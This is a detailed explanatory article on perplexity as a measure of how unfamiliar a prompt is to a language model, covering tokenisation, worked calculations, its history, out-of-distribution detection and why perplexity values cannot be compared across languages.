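# Perplexity as a measure of how unfamiliar a prompt is to a language model, and its use across languages

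## What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicted a given text, on average. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. The more probability the model gave to what actually followed, the lower the perplexity. Speech-recognition researchers introduced the measure in the 1970s, and it is now the usual way to score a language model without first building it into a translator or a chatbot.

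People use perplexity to evaluate either models or texts, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* distinguishes the two uses. To evaluate a model, they calculate its perplexity on the kind of text it trained on and treat the result as a score for the model. The same calculation, with the model held fixed, indicates how closely a text resembles the training data. People who call a prompt (the text a user sends to a model) "unfamiliar" are using perplexity in this second way. Some researchers also use it to explain why models refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in others.

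### How a text becomes tokens

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens, which can be words, parts of words, characters or single bytes. A fixed procedure called the tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, using only those on a set list called the vocabulary.

Smith (2017) explains in *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* that no list of words is ever complete, because people borrow and invent words, many languages freely build new ones out of parts, and spelling varies. A word-based model has to replace every word that isn't on its list with a single "unknown" symbol. Using single characters as units avoids this problem but makes sequences very long.

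Most current models use something in between, usually byte-pair encoding. Sennrich and colleagues introduced it to language processing in 2016, and OpenAI's GPT-2 made it popular three years later, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. The university's *Tokenization* lecture describes the procedure, which needs a collection of documents and a target vocabulary size. The procedure splits the documents into words and starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It then repeatedly counts all pairs of neighbouring tokens and joins the most frequent pair into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches its target size.

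In a collection of five words, *tea tea tea teas pea*, the pair *e–a* occurs five times, more than any other, so *ea* becomes a token. The most frequent pair is then *t–ea*, with four occurrences, so *tea* becomes a token too. If the merging stops there, the tokeniser leaves *tea* whole, splits *teas* into *tea* and *s*, and splits *sea*, which is not in the collection, into *s* and *ea*. With a real collection, common words mostly stay whole and rare ones are split. A word's length matters little. In the notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, *undoubtedly* stays whole because it is in the vocabulary.

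The toy tokeniser cannot represent *tofu* because its vocabulary lacks *o*, *f* and *u*. Real tokenisers commonly avoid this problem with byte fallback. Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, so a vocabulary that includes all 256 of them can spell out any text. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and an Amharic letter takes three. An Amharic letter without its own token therefore becomes three tokens, which is one reason token counts differ between languages. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* that with subword tokens a text can never contain an unseen token. Every string therefore has a tokenisation, and a model can compute a perplexity for it.

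### From probabilities to perplexity

Given the tokens so far, a model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a sensible model gives a fair share of the probability to *blue*, *green* or *clear* and almost none to *refrigerator*. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that a single pass over a text yields these predictions for every position at once. Evaluators can therefore score a text without having the model generate anything. They feed the text in and look up the probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position. Because nothing precedes the first token, they commonly put a special beginning-of-text marker before it.

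Multiplying all these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text. That product shrinks with every token and soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so in practice people add logarithms instead. The negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what came next is the surprisal of that token:

surprisal of xᵢ = −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so the probability is that of token *i* given all the tokens before it. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0 bits, a token with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. Most software uses natural logarithms, which give surprisal in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

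The average surprisal per token is the cross-entropy of the text under the model. Perplexity is what comes out when one undoes the logarithm of that average. For a text of N tokens:

in nats: perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

in bits: perplexity = 2 ^ ( −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, part of the documentation of a widely used software library, uses the first form. Smith uses the second. Both give the same number because the exponentiation in each form reverses its logarithm.

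Suppose a tokeniser cuts "Thank you for coming" into four tokens, one per word, and a model gives them these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank | 1/8 | 3 | 2.079 |
| you | 1/2 | 1 | 0.693 |
| for | 1/2 | 1 | 0.693 |
| coming | 1/8 | 3 | 2.079 |
| Sum | | 8 | 5.545 |
| Average | | 2 | 1.386 |

The perplexity is 2² = 4, or e^1.386 = 4. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, which confirms the result without logarithms. The sum before averaging, 8 bits, is the sentence's surprisal. Surprisal grows with the length of a text, but perplexity does not necessarily.

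If the last word changes so that the sentence reads "Thank you for gravel", and the model gives *gravel* a probability of 1/2048, the surprisal of that word is 11 bits. The sum rises to 16 bits and the average to 4. The perplexity quadruples to 16, although the model's predictions for the other three tokens are unchanged. A single rare word can therefore greatly raise the perplexity of a short prompt.

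### An equivalent number of choices

A perplexity of 4 means that the model had the same average surprisal as if it had faced four equally likely options at every step. But in the example, the model was never choosing among exactly four words, and the probabilities it assigned ranged from 1/8 to 1/2.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language of three words: red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, and its perplexity on the text "red red red red blue" is 1.89. All three words are still possible, but the effective number of choices has fallen below two. Perplexity depends on the probability the model gave to the words that occurred, not on how often its top guess was correct. The second model's top guess is always red, which is correct for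 four of the five words, so its accuracy on this text is 80 per cent, not 1/1.89, or 53 per cent.

Smith gives two reference points for the scale. A model that correctly predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value, and one that spreads its probability evenly over its vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has a vocabulary of about 248,320 entries, according to *Chapter 2 · Tokenization*, an unofficial tutorial, so uniform guessing would give it a loss of about 17.9 bits per token.

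A model that is confident and wrong can do worse than uniform guessing, so its perplexity can exceed the vocabulary size. The second colour model, for example, has a perplexity of 10 on the text "blue green blue", although the language has only three words. If a model gives a probability of exactly zero to a token that appears in the text, the perplexity is infinite. This was a problem for older models that worked by counting which words had followed which.

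Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so a prompt's perplexity means little unless the model is named. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million words from the same paper. The model that used only word frequencies had a perplexity of 962, the one that also used the preceding word had 170, and the one that used the two preceding words had 109.

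### From Shannon's guessing game to speech recognition

The idea behind perplexity is older than the term. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined the entropy of a language as, roughly, the average information each letter carries. He later tried to measure it for English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits. Accounting for how common each letter is lowers the figure to 4.14 bits, and using statistics that span eight letters lowers it to roughly 2.3.

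Shannon could not get much further with tables of letter sequences, so he used a human predictor. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, trying again after each mistake, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. In one passage, the subject guessed 79 of 102 symbols correctly on the first try. From such counts, Shannon worked out that a reader who knows the preceding 100 letters faces between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty about the next one, though he warned of considerable sampling error. This is a perplexity of between about 1.5 and 2.5 equally likely characters, out of 27 including the space.

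The word "perplexity" came from speech recognition. In 1977 Bahl, Baker, Jelinek and Mercer presented it to the Acoustical Society of America as a measure of the difficulty of a recognition task. That difficulty depends less on the size of the vocabulary than on the number of words that are plausible at each point. *PERFORMANCE VS. PERPLEXITY*, a table of speech tasks, lists spoken digits, with 11 words, at a perplexity of 11, since any digit may follow any other. Air-travel enquiries have 1,800 words but a perplexity of only 12. The table also shows a task made up of letters and digits with a perplexity of 36 and an 8 per cent error rate, while a 1,000-word task with a perplexity of 60 has half that error rate. The first task is harder than its perplexity suggests because many letters sound alike, which perplexity does not measure.

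Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, took up Shannon's problem using a language model instead of a human guesser. They trained the model on 583 million words, ran it on a standard corpus of 5.96 million characters, and found a cross-entropy of 1.75 bits per character, a perplexity of about 3.4. They called this an upper bound because, over a long enough text, the cross-entropy under any model is at least as high as the entropy of the language itself, and the excess measures the model's inaccuracy. A high perplexity can therefore arise because the text is hard for anyone to predict or because this particular model is bad at predicting it. Only the second is unfamiliarity in the ordinary sense, and perplexity alone does not show how much each contributes.

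### Safety failures and two open questions

A base model has learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, producing an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. A refusal is a reply that declines the request. A deflection is a reply that neither refuses nor helps, often because the model did not understand the request. The unsafe response rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content. When the requests are attacks, papers usually call this the attack success rate. A low-resource language, such as Zulu or Scottish Gaelic, has little text available for training models compared with English.

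Explaining unsafe responses in low-resource languages by perplexity requires settling two questions, the first of which is whether perplexity can be compared across languages at all. Jurafsky and Martin, like Smith, warn that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if their vocabularies are identical. The choice of unit also matters, even within English. When the total surprisal that Brown and colleagues measured is divided by the corpus's roughly one million words instead of its characters, the perplexity is above 1,200 instead of 3.4, for the same model and text. A single model uses the same vocabulary for two languages, but its tokeniser may split one of them into far smaller pieces. Researchers have proposed other units, such as bits per byte, to get around this.

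A prompt's perplexity may not predict a safety failure, because it measures how well the model predicted the request, while a safety failure occurs in the reply. Jurafsky and Martin say that lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on practical tasks but does not guarantee it, and they advise testing the model on the task itself. Here, that task is refusing harmful requests. A model might predict a request in Zulu very badly and still refuse it, or understand it too poorly to give a harmful reply.

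## How a prompt is scored, and when a high score means unfamiliar

Two researchers can correctly compute different perplexities for the same prompt because the formula leaves several choices open. They must choose a scoring model, which tokens to count, how much context to give each token, and how to combine the surprisals into a single number.

### Choosing a scoring model

The obvious choice for scoring a prompt is the target model, whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain. Scoring requires the probability of each token in the prompt, but Biderman and colleagues point out that many commercial interfaces do not provide these probabilities. Researchers studying a closed chatbot may therefore have to score the prompt with an open model. The score then measures how unfamiliar the prompt is to the open model, and it applies to the chatbot only if both models predict the same texts badly.

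There is some evidence that perplexity rankings of ordinary English prompts carry over from one model to another. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) used two large models, OPT 175B and Bloom, to rank around a hundred or more English prompts by perplexity for each of several tasks. On average, 7.1 of the ten lowest-perplexity prompts were the same for both models. Two models may not agree as closely in Zulu, where one may have trained on far more text than the other.

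Researchers must also choose between a base model and an instruction-tuned one. Instruction tuning uses example conversations, each with a user's request and a good reply, and adjusts the model to reduce its average surprisal, known in training as the loss. Developers commonly compute this loss only on the assistant's replies, by giving the user's tokens a label that means "ignore". Hugging Face's perplexity tutorial uses such a label, −100, to exclude tokens that serve only as context. The model still uses the user's words to predict the reply, but it is not trained to predict those words. Some developers instead train on the whole conversation.

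An instruction-tuned model learns to predict users' prompts mostly during its earlier training as a base model. Tuning on replies changes the same weights, so it shifts predictions for user text as a side effect. A prompt's perplexity can therefore change after tuning even though the model has seen no more text like it. If most of the example conversations are in English, the shift may also differ between languages. A base model is better for measuring how closely a prompt resembles the original training text. The instruction-tuned model's own score is still worth reporting when the aim is to explain that model's behaviour, ideally next to the base model's.

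### Which tokens count

Chatbots receive each prompt inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. A researcher can omit the template, supply it as context without scoring it, or include its tokens in the average. Supplying it as context changes the model's predictions for the user's words. Including its tokens in the average lowers the perplexity if the model predicts them well, especially when the prompt is short. A base model that has never seen the markers may predict them badly, which raises the perplexity.

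Hugging Face's code compares each prediction with the token that follows, so it never scores the first token of the input. If the input starts with a beginning-of-text marker, only the marker goes unscored. Some tokenisers add this marker automatically. With others, the person measuring perplexity has to decide whether to add it, because without it the prompt's first token is left out of the calculation.

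A third decision is whether to average over the whole prompt or to slide a window along it and keep the highest average found. The earlier examples "Thank you for coming" (3, 1, 1 and 3 bits) and "Thank you for gravel" (3, 1, 1 and 11 bits) show how much these decisions matter:

| Scoring choice | Perplexity of "… coming" | Perplexity of "… gravel" |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all four words | 4 | 16 |
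| First word unscored | 3.2 | 20.2 |
| Four template tokens included, at 0 bits each | 2 | 4 |
| Highest average over two neighbouring words | 4 | 64 |

Leaving out the first word, *Thank*, lowers the first sentence's score because *Thank* is harder to predict than the average word in that sentence. It raises the second sentence's score because *Thank* is easier to predict than the average word there.

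The windowed maximum is useful for finding a short strange passage inside an ordinary prompt. Suppose 80 tokens of a 100-token prompt carry 3 bits each and the other 20, all in a row, carry 12 each. The average over the whole prompt gives a perplexity of about 28, while the highest 20-token window gives 4,096. However, a longer prompt contains more windows, so its maximum tends to be higher even when nothing in it is odd. Any threshold on the score has to allow for prompt length.

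Long texts are harder to score because a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. For GPT-2 the limit is 1,024. Hugging Face cut a collection of Wikipedia articles into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, scored them with a large version of GPT-2, and got a perplexity of 19.44. Tokens near the start of each block were hard to predict because they had almost no context. When Hugging Face instead moved the window forward 512 tokens at a time and scored only the new tokens, the perplexity fell to 16.44. Biderman and colleagues note that separate blocks favour models with longer context windows. Most single prompts fit into one window, so this matters mainly for very long ones.

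### Why short prompts give noisy scores

Scoring the same prompt twice with the same setup gives the same number. But that number is a noisy estimate of how well the model predicts a kind of text, such as requests in Zulu. One unexpected word moves the average of a short prompt far more than that of a long article.

If the surprisal of individual tokens has a standard deviation of s bits, the average over N tokens has a standard error of roughly s/√N. This treats the tokens as independent, which is only approximately true. With a standard deviation of 3 bits, the average for a ten-token prompt has a standard error of 0.95 bits, which multiplies or divides the prompt's perplexity by 1.9. For a thousand tokens, the factor is 1.07.

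Short prompts also tend to score higher than long ones, because a larger share of their tokens has little context. Gonen and colleagues reduced noise by combining each prompt with 1,000 different inputs, such as news articles to classify, and averaging the perplexities. Researchers comparing languages also average over many prompts.

### Four things perplexity is mistaken for

Low perplexity does not necessarily mean that a text was common in the training data. A model may have memorised a poem that is rare in its training data. Once the first line has identified the poem, the model predicts almost every word, and the perplexity approaches 1. An equally rare poem that the model has not memorised can have a much higher perplexity. A string of 500 letter *k*s may not appear in the training data, yet after a few repetitions the next *k* is easy to predict. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts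 and How to Detect Them* (2021), a comparison of methods for spotting texts unlike the training data, reports that repetition raised the probability of a text so much that language models used as detectors failed to flag it.

Gonen and colleagues wanted to count how often their prompts appeared in OPT's training data. Only 9 of the 108 prompts for one task appeared there word for word, so they used perplexity as a substitute. Perplexity also reflects similar phrases and general patterns of the language, which an exact count misses.

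**Novelty of meaning.** The question "Who chaired the inquiry into the Port Ellery ferry fire?" is about an invented event, so its subject is new to any model. But most of its words are easy to predict, because apart from the name it is an ordinary English question.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* found that perplexity was better at detecting unfamiliar wording than unfamiliar subjects. The experimenters trained GPT-2 further on one collection of texts, then scored new texts from that collection and texts from elsewhere. They reported the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen outside text gets a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen inside one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the ranking is backwards. When the style or domain changed, for instance from film reviews to reviews of businesses, the AUROC was between 0.680 and 0.989. When only the topics were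 new, it was 0.602 for news and 0.754 for encyclopaedia entries. The confidence of a trained topic classifier did better on new topics, at 0.789 and 0.888.

**The model's own uncertainty.** Before the next token is known, one can measure how widely the model spreads its probability. This is the entropy of the prediction, the surprisal the model would have on average if its probabilities were correct:

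entropy at position i = −Σ p(v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) · log₂ p(v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The earlier colour model gives red a probability of 0.8 and green and blue 0.1 each, so its entropy at every step is 0.92 bits, equivalent to 1.89 equally likely choices. On the text "blue green blue", its average surprisal is 3.32 bits, which gives a perplexity of 10.

A string of random digits can also have a perplexity of 10, even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. If each digit is one token, the best any model can do is give each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10, which makes entropy and average surprisal both 3.32 bits. The resulting perplexity is lower than the 16.44 that GPT-2 scored on Wikipedia, even though the digits are completely unpredictable. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes would give the same string a perplexity of 1,000. Subtracting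 entropy from surprisal distinguishes the two cases, because the difference averages 2.4 bits per word for "blue green blue" and zero for the digits.

Perplexity does not measure whether a model understands a prompt. A request full of typing errors can have a high perplexity and still get a sensible answer. The string of *k*s has a low perplexity, although it contains nothing to understand. A model may also recite the memorised poem perfectly but explain it badly. Researchers have to test understanding by examining what the model does with the prompt, for example by asking it for a translation or a paraphrase. A high perplexity on a Zulu request is only a reason to run such a test.

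### When unfamiliar data looks more likely

A model trained on familiar inputs can give unfamiliar ones a higher probability, so flagging low-probability inputs can fail badly as a way to detect unfamiliar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this for images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and measured its bits per dimension, the image counterpart of average surprisal per token. New pictures from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits. Photographs of house numbers, from a collection the model had never seen, averaged only 2.389, which means the model gave them a higher probability.

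The same thing happened when they trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher probability. Other kinds of model showed the effect too, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece much as a language model predicts text. Nalisnick and colleagues could partly explain the effect for a simplified version of Glow by the spread of the pixel values, which is smaller in the house-number pictures.

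Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that this result, which many researchers called a paradox, is not one, and basic probability supports them. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Its average surprisal is 0.74 bits per toss, compared with 0.97 for a sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet 100 heads in a row would be strong evidence that someone had switched the coin. The string of *k*s is a similar case in text. A high probability under one model does not show that the input came from the source the model learned, because another source might make the same input more probable.

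Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore compared two models. They had trained a model on DNA sequences from known bacteria and found that its probabilities barely distinguished these from unknown bacteria, with an AUROC of 0.626. The probabilities depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence, a general property that says little about the species. Their remedy treats every input as a mixture of background, such as the common function words in a text, and meaningful content. They trained a second, background model on the same data after randomly replacing some of the letters, typically 10 to 20 per cent, which destroys the content but preserves the general statistics. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

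LLR(x) = log p_main(x) − log p_background(x)

The background cancels out of the ratio if both models predict it equally well. Suppose a familiar text has 60 bits of surprisal from its background and 30 from its content, 90 in all, while an unfamiliar text with a plainer background has 30 and 45, or 75 in all. The main model gives the unfamiliar text the higher probability. If the background model's totals are 110 bits for the familiar text and 75 for the unfamiliar one, they exceed the main model's by 20 bits and zero, so the ratio ranks the two texts correctly. In Ren and colleagues' experiment with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, using the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931.

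Scores for text can be reversed just as badly, but for a reason that perplexity largely avoids. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 further on posts from online discussion groups, then tried to detect sentences from film reviews by their low total probability. The AUROC was 0.008, which means the scores ranked the two kinds of text almost perfectly backwards. This happened because the posts were much longer than the review sentences, and longer texts have lower total probabilities. Perplexity adjusts for length by dividing the log probability by the number of tokens. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts* used perplexity for this reason, and none of its 14 main comparisons came out backwards. Predictable background does still affect scores for text, as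 the repetition result shows.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a likelihood ratio, comparing the original Llama with the version they had trained further, and it separated the posts from the review sentences perfectly. It worked less well on short questions. For a model specialised in mathematics, the ratio computed on the question alone gave AUROCs of 0.21, 0.13 and 0.97 against three sets of general questions. Computing it on the model's answer instead raised the first two to 0.64 and 0.61. On spam text messages, probability alone did better than the ratio, scoring 0.960 against 0.866. The researchers suggest that the deliberate misspellings in spam are unlike natural language, so a general language model is a poor standard of comparison.

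These experiments had a well-defined collection of familiar texts, such as discussion posts or mathematics problems, but a general chatbot does not. Anyone applying a likelihood ratio to its prompts must first decide what to measure unfamiliarity against. For a prompt in Zulu, the comparison could be with other Zulu text or with the same request in English.

### Whether familiar prompts work better

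Gonen and colleagues provided early evidence that lower-perplexity prompts get better results. In their experiments, small differences in wording had large effects. For example, OPT 175B classified news articles with 40.9 per cent accuracy when asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2 per cent when asked "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" They suspected that the model did better with wording closer to its training data. They wrote a few prompts for each task, then expanded the set by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and by translating them into other languages and back. They then compared each prompt's perplexity with the probability the model gave to the correct answers.

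For OPT 175B, prompts with lower perplexity often did better, but this depended on the task. The correlation between perplexity and performance was −0.63 on one set of news articles, −0.50 for classifying encyclopaedia entries and −0.41 for predicting antonyms. For judging whether sentences were grammatical, it was −0.15, which was not statistically significant. For film reviews it was +0.35, so prompts with higher perplexity tended to do better.

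The practical gains were also small. Choosing the three lowest-perplexity prompts instead of the handwritten ones raised average accuracy by 1.8 percentage points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom. Results on individual tasks varied more, with OPT gaining 10.2 points on one news task and Bloom losing 12.5 on another.

Some of the correlation may also have causes other than familiarity. In the task of translating single words, prompts that put the words in quotation marks had both lower perplexity and better results. Quotation marks may help simply because they show where the answer should go. Among the prompts with quotation marks, the correlation for OPT 175B was still negative, between −0.28 and −0.38, but weaker than across all prompts. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) offers a way to investigate such cases by comparing pairs of prompts that differ in a few decisive words.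 It calculates the change in perplexity for each token and the proportion of the total change that falls on those words. If most of the change falls elsewhere, the overall difference is weak evidence about the decisive words.

Gonen and colleagues studied reasonable English prompts for ordinary tasks, and they warn that their results may not extend to other models or to arbitrary strings of tokens. They used base models, which had not been trained to refuse requests.

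### Testing an unfamiliarity explanation

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) used perplexity to test whether unfamiliarity could explain why instruction-tuned models give much shorter and less thorough answers when a trivial restriction, such as "Do not use any commas", is added to a question. Across seven models, ratings of comprehensiveness fell by 14 to 48 per cent. One possible explanation was that long answers without commas are so unlike the training data that the models cannot readily produce them.

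The researchers combined ten questions with two restrictions, no commas and no use of the word "the", which gave 20 cases for each of three models. In each case they collected an unrestricted answer, an answer written under the restriction, and a rewritten answer, which the model first wrote freely and then revised to obey the restriction. They calculated the perplexity of each answer, given the question, under the corresponding base model. If unfamiliarity were the cause, the long rewritten answers should have had a much higher perplexity than the unrestricted ones.

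| Model | Unrestricted | Written under the restriction | Rewritten | Rewritten ÷ unrestricted | Length kept after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.15 | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.51 | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.54 | 59% |

For Llama and Mistral, the rewritten answers were only slightly to moderately less predictable than the unrestricted ones, and the models could clearly write them. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models plan a short answer as soon as they read the restriction. They accept that unfamiliarity plays a secondary role for Qwen, whose ratio reached 3.28 for answers without commas.

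They regard another comparison as their strongest evidence. Qwen's short answers had a higher perplexity than its rewritten ones, 5.6 against 5.1, when they should have had a lower one if models simply drifted towards more probable text. Llama's results were similar, but Mistral's short answers had a lower perplexity than its rewritten ones, 2.2 against 2.8. The comparison also mixes texts of very different lengths, and short texts tend to score higher. Qwen's restricted answers were only 13 per cent as long as its unrestricted ones.

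The researchers also tested the base models with the same restrictions, and the results strengthen the case against unfamiliarity. Comprehensiveness fell by 8 per cent for Llama and 11 per cent for Mistral and rose by 7 per cent for Qwen, while the instruction-tuned versions lost 25.9, 17.4 and 48.1 per cent. If restricted text were too unlike the training data, the base models should have done badly as well. However, all the perplexities in this test were measured on answers, so they do not show whether the prompts were unfamiliar.

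## Why a value such as 887.32 cannot be compared across languages

Perplexity is calculated from the average surprisal per token, so it is not comparable across languages that need different numbers of tokens for the same text. Suppose a set of prompts has a perplexity of 887.32 in one language and 40 in English. If that language needs twice as many tokens as English, the model's total surprisal is 3.7 times as high as for the English prompts, so the model predicts that language much worse. If it needs half as many tokens, the same perplexities mean that total surprisal is 8 per cent lower than in English, so the model does not predict that language worse.

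### What the number stands for

A perplexity of 887.32 corresponds to an average surprisal of 6.79 nats (its natural logarithm), or 9.79 bits, per token. Whether that is bad depends on how much text a token covers. An English token averages roughly four bytes, which gives 2.45 bits per byte. That score is poor but not absurd, since the model that Brown and colleagues built in 1992 achieved 1.75 bits per character, and an English character takes one byte.

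If every token is a single byte, a perplexity of 887.32 means 9.79 bits per byte. This is worse than guessing at random among the 256 possible byte values, which takes 8 bits per byte, a perplexity of 256. A model can do worse than random guessing because it spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, and much of that probability may go to tokens longer than one byte.

### The same surprisal over more tokens

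A prompt of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 887.32 has a total surprisal of 196 bits. Suppose its translation has exactly the same total but a different number of tokens. The perplexity of the translation is then

new perplexity = old perplexity ^ (old token count ÷ new token count)

| Tokens in the translation | Average surprisal (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (half as many) | 19.59 | about 787,000 |
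| 20 (the same number) | 9.79 | 887.32 |
| 40 (twice as many) | 4.90 | 29.8 |
| 60 (three times as many) | 3.26 | 9.61 |
| 300 (fifteen times as many) | 0.65 | 1.57 |

The last row shows an extreme but real case. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that the same text could require up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

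In practice, total surprisal rarely stays the same across languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a comparison of 23 languages, explains that total surprisal and token count both rise in lower-resource languages, because the model predicts the content less well and the tokeniser splits it into more pieces. Perplexity rises only if total surprisal grows by a larger factor than the token count. If both double, perplexity stays the same.

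Even within one language, a change in the number of tokens can lower perplexity and be mistaken for an improvement in the model. In Telugu, as in many Indian scripts, consonants and vowel signs combine into larger written units, which ordinary tokenisers sometimes split. *Type-Driven Tokenization for Brahmic Scripts* (2026) presents a way to prevent this and tests it by training small models on Telugu text. Perplexity fell from 159 to 92 with byte-pair encoding and from 166 to 85 with Unigram, another algorithm. The paper describes this as a 50 per cent reduction in perplexity for about 10 per cent more tokens.

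Much of that reduction comes from the extra tokens. Relative to GPT-4o's tokeniser, the token count rose from 0.64 to 0.72 with byte-pair encoding and from 0.65 to 0.71 with Unigram. By the formula above, these increases alone would lower perplexity from 159 to about 91 with byte-pair encoding and from 166 to about 108 with Unigram. Total surprisal therefore fell by about 5 per cent with Unigram and hardly changed with byte-pair encoding. These estimates are rough because the published ratios are rounded and may not come from the same text as the perplexities. Keeping written units whole may still have other benefits, but the halved perplexity is weak evidence of them.

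### Why one language takes more tokens than another

Researchers usually compare token counts on parallel text, the same content written in several languages. A common choice is FLORES-200, a set of sentences that translators put into about 200 languages. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, used an extended version of it to compare African languages with English under recent tokenisers. The figures below are tokens per word, divided by the English figure for the same tokeniser:

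| Language | GPT-4 (about 100,000 entries) | GPT-5 (about 200,000) | Llama 4 (about 200,000) | Gemma 4 (about 262,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| N'Ko | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

Somide presents these ratios as the extra tokens that speakers need to express the same meaning, but that is only true if both languages use the same number of words to express it. In the Bible texts that Schwartz, Tyers and colleagues (2020) collected for *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling*, the New Testament has 210,395 words in English and 110,977 in Inuktitut. If Inuktitut took twice as many tokens per word as English, it would still need only about 5 per cent more tokens in total. Somide also warns that word boundaries are hard to determine automatically in Amharic's script and in languages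 with long compound forms, such as Xhosa.

Because byte-pair encoding favours frequent sequences, a language's share of the tokeniser's training text strongly affects how many tokens its text is split into. In the table, the Amharic ratio is 7.36 for GPT-5 and 3.05 for Llama 4. Their tokenisers have vocabularies of similar size, so the most likely explanation is that Llama 4's was trained on more Amharic. For N'Ko, all four ratios are close to 9, which Somide attributes to the lack of any substantial N'Ko vocabulary in these tokenisers. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenisers, shows the effect of training text under more controlled conditions. A tokeniser trained on six high-resource languages had narrower coverage of the languages in the test than one trained on a balanced mixture of 30.

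Script matters partly for the same reason. Languages in the Latin alphabet can reuse pieces that a tokeniser learned from English, and their basic letters take one byte each. Under GPT-5's tokeniser, Bambara, a West African language, has a ratio of 1.98 in Latin letters, compared with 8.92 for N'Ko-script text that Somide treats as the same language. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Tamasheq, a Saharan language, whose token count fell the most of any language plotted when the text changed from its native Tifinagh script to Latin letters.

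The same paper reports that Shan, a language of Myanmar, needs 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokeniser of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but less than half as many as English with that of multilingual BERT, an older Google model. The second figure is probably low because BERT's tokeniser loses most of the text's content, not because it covers Shan well. It has no byte fallback, and it replaces a whole word with one "unknown" token if the word contains characters missing from the vocabulary.

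Word structure also affects token counts. In St. Lawrence Island Yupik, a language of Alaska and Siberia, the single word *aghnaaguq* means "she is a woman". Speakers of such languages build many words as they speak, so few complete words occur often enough to get their own token. Schwartz and colleagues report that a previously unseen word form appears about every three words in the Inuktitut New Testament, compared with about every 39 words in English.

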